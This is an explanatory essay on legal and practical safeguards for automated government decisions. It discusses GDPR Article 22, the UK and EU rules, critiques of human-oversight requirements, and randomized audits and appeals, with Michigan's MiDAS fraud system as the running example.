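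Under European law, protection against automated decisions depends first on whether a person took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents to it. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

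An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By similar reasoning, Article 22 would probably still have covered a Michigan fraud decision made by an examiner who had to find fraud whenever a claimant did not respond.

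Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, as long as people can learn about them, comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

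Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will apply to public benefit systems from December 2027. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give those people training and authority, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

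Michigan responded to MiDAS with a law that prohibits fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The law would have stopped the 40,195 automated findings. It might also have stopped the other 22,589, depending on how much an investigator has to do.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often make its recommendations worse when they intervene. The policies can do harm because they let an agency defend a faulty system by pointing to the person in charge of checking it. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

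Green wants agencies to justify their systems before using them. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Human reviewers can have purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, notes that a person may be there to explain a decision, treat the claimant with respect, take responsibility or slow the process down. They argue that lawmakers should state which of these they want and give the reviewer the means to do it. A caseworker who listens to a claimant may be worth having even if she is no more accurate than the computer, but that doesn't justify presenting her as a safeguard against errors.

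Removing the person might also make matters worse. Michigan's error rate was much higher in cases with no human involvement, and on the most favourable reading of the figures, investigators caught 86% of the false accusations. Green could answer that the agency should not have used the system at either error rate, and that the agency never measured what its investigators contributed.

Michigan also illustrates a weakness in Green's own proposal. The agency's forms had passed a drafting team, the legal department, the policy unit and the director. When the US Labor Department warned in September 2015 that an automated system may not make fraud determinations, the director replied that staff had spent "countless hours" reading the manuals and found no such limit. An agency that believed this could have written a persuasive justification for MiDAS, so Green's proposal would depend heavily on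 outsiders who could see test results and had the power to reject the system.

Green's argument is persuasive for the most common requirement, that a person approve each case. The evidence is more encouraging for reviews that give the reviewer time, new information or authority over more than one case.

### Forms of review with better evidence

American states have long used random samples to check past decisions in unemployment insurance. Under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, they investigate samples of payments and denials every week, contacting claimants and employers instead of relying on the file. Michigan could have examined a similar sample of its fraud findings from the first month.

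Organizations can also use samples to decide which decisions to automate. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) considers companies that use a fraud score to approve a payment, block it or send it to an analyst. In Deng's method, the company randomly audits some of the payments it would otherwise handle automatically. It may automate an action only while an upper bound on the error rate, plus an allowance for the age of the audits, stays below a limit set in advance.

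In one example, 6,643 audits of payments with low scores had found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.3%. The upper bound on that rate was 1.9%, below the 2% limit, so the company could approve such payments automatically. Of the next 3,267 payments, it approved 2,777 this way and sent 490 to analysts. The analysts also audited 308 of the approved payments, so they reviewed 798 in total, or 24% of all payments.

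More auditing reduces analysts' total work only up to a point. In the same dataset of online payments, with labels arriving three days late, analysts reviewed 27% of all payments when the company audited 5%, because it had too little evidence to automate more. They reviewed 23% at an audit rate of 10%, but at 30% the audits themselves raised the figure to 38%. Deng also proves that no amount of past evidence can guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it changes.

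The results for blocking are the most relevant to Michigan, because accusing someone of fraud resembles blocking a payment. In two of the three main datasets, the audits never provided enough evidence to let the company block payments automatically, although they supported approving most payments. An agency using this method might therefore have been allowed to automate payments but not accusations.

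Deng simulated the audits by taking public datasets that already recorded which transactions were fraudulent and revealing some of these labels as if an analyst had just found them. Real analysts make mistakes, and an agency investigating intent has no such label to reveal. The paper is also a single-author preprint about payments instead of benefits. It supports the reasoning behind randomised audits, but it is not evidence that a public agency has made them work.

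An agency can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by planting cases it knows to be wrong. Suppose it adds 50 such cases to a reviewer's pile and she rejects 30. She catches about 60% of errors, give or take roughly 13 percentage points. If she has also correctly rejected 120 real cases, the real cases probably included about 200 errors, of which she missed about 80. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The agency also has to remove the planted cases before anyone receives a letter.

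Airports have long used the method by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. The method may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Errors are also rare for someone reviewing a system that is usually right, which makes them easier to miss.

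Appeals bring in information that the computer never had. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions that came before them, across all types of cases. But appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period, about 7%. For appeals to help more people, claimants need to receive a notice that explains the accusation, along with the wage records behind the finding. MiDAS's notices gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid claimants, but not its reasons for thinking they had lied. Collection should also stop until someone has decided the case, which would have spared Bauserman the loss of his refund.

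The most effective intervention in Michigan was switching off the automatic fraud findings. In about August 2015, staff told the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she ordered the agency to stop using it for these decisions. Her order protected every later claimant from an automatic accusation, including people who would never have appealed. It came 22 months after the launch because nobody had to check the error rate and there was no agreed limit that would have triggered a halt. An agency could set a maximum error rate before it starts, and let an official outside the fraud and collections units suspend new findings and collection on old ones when the error rate in a random sample exceeds that limit.
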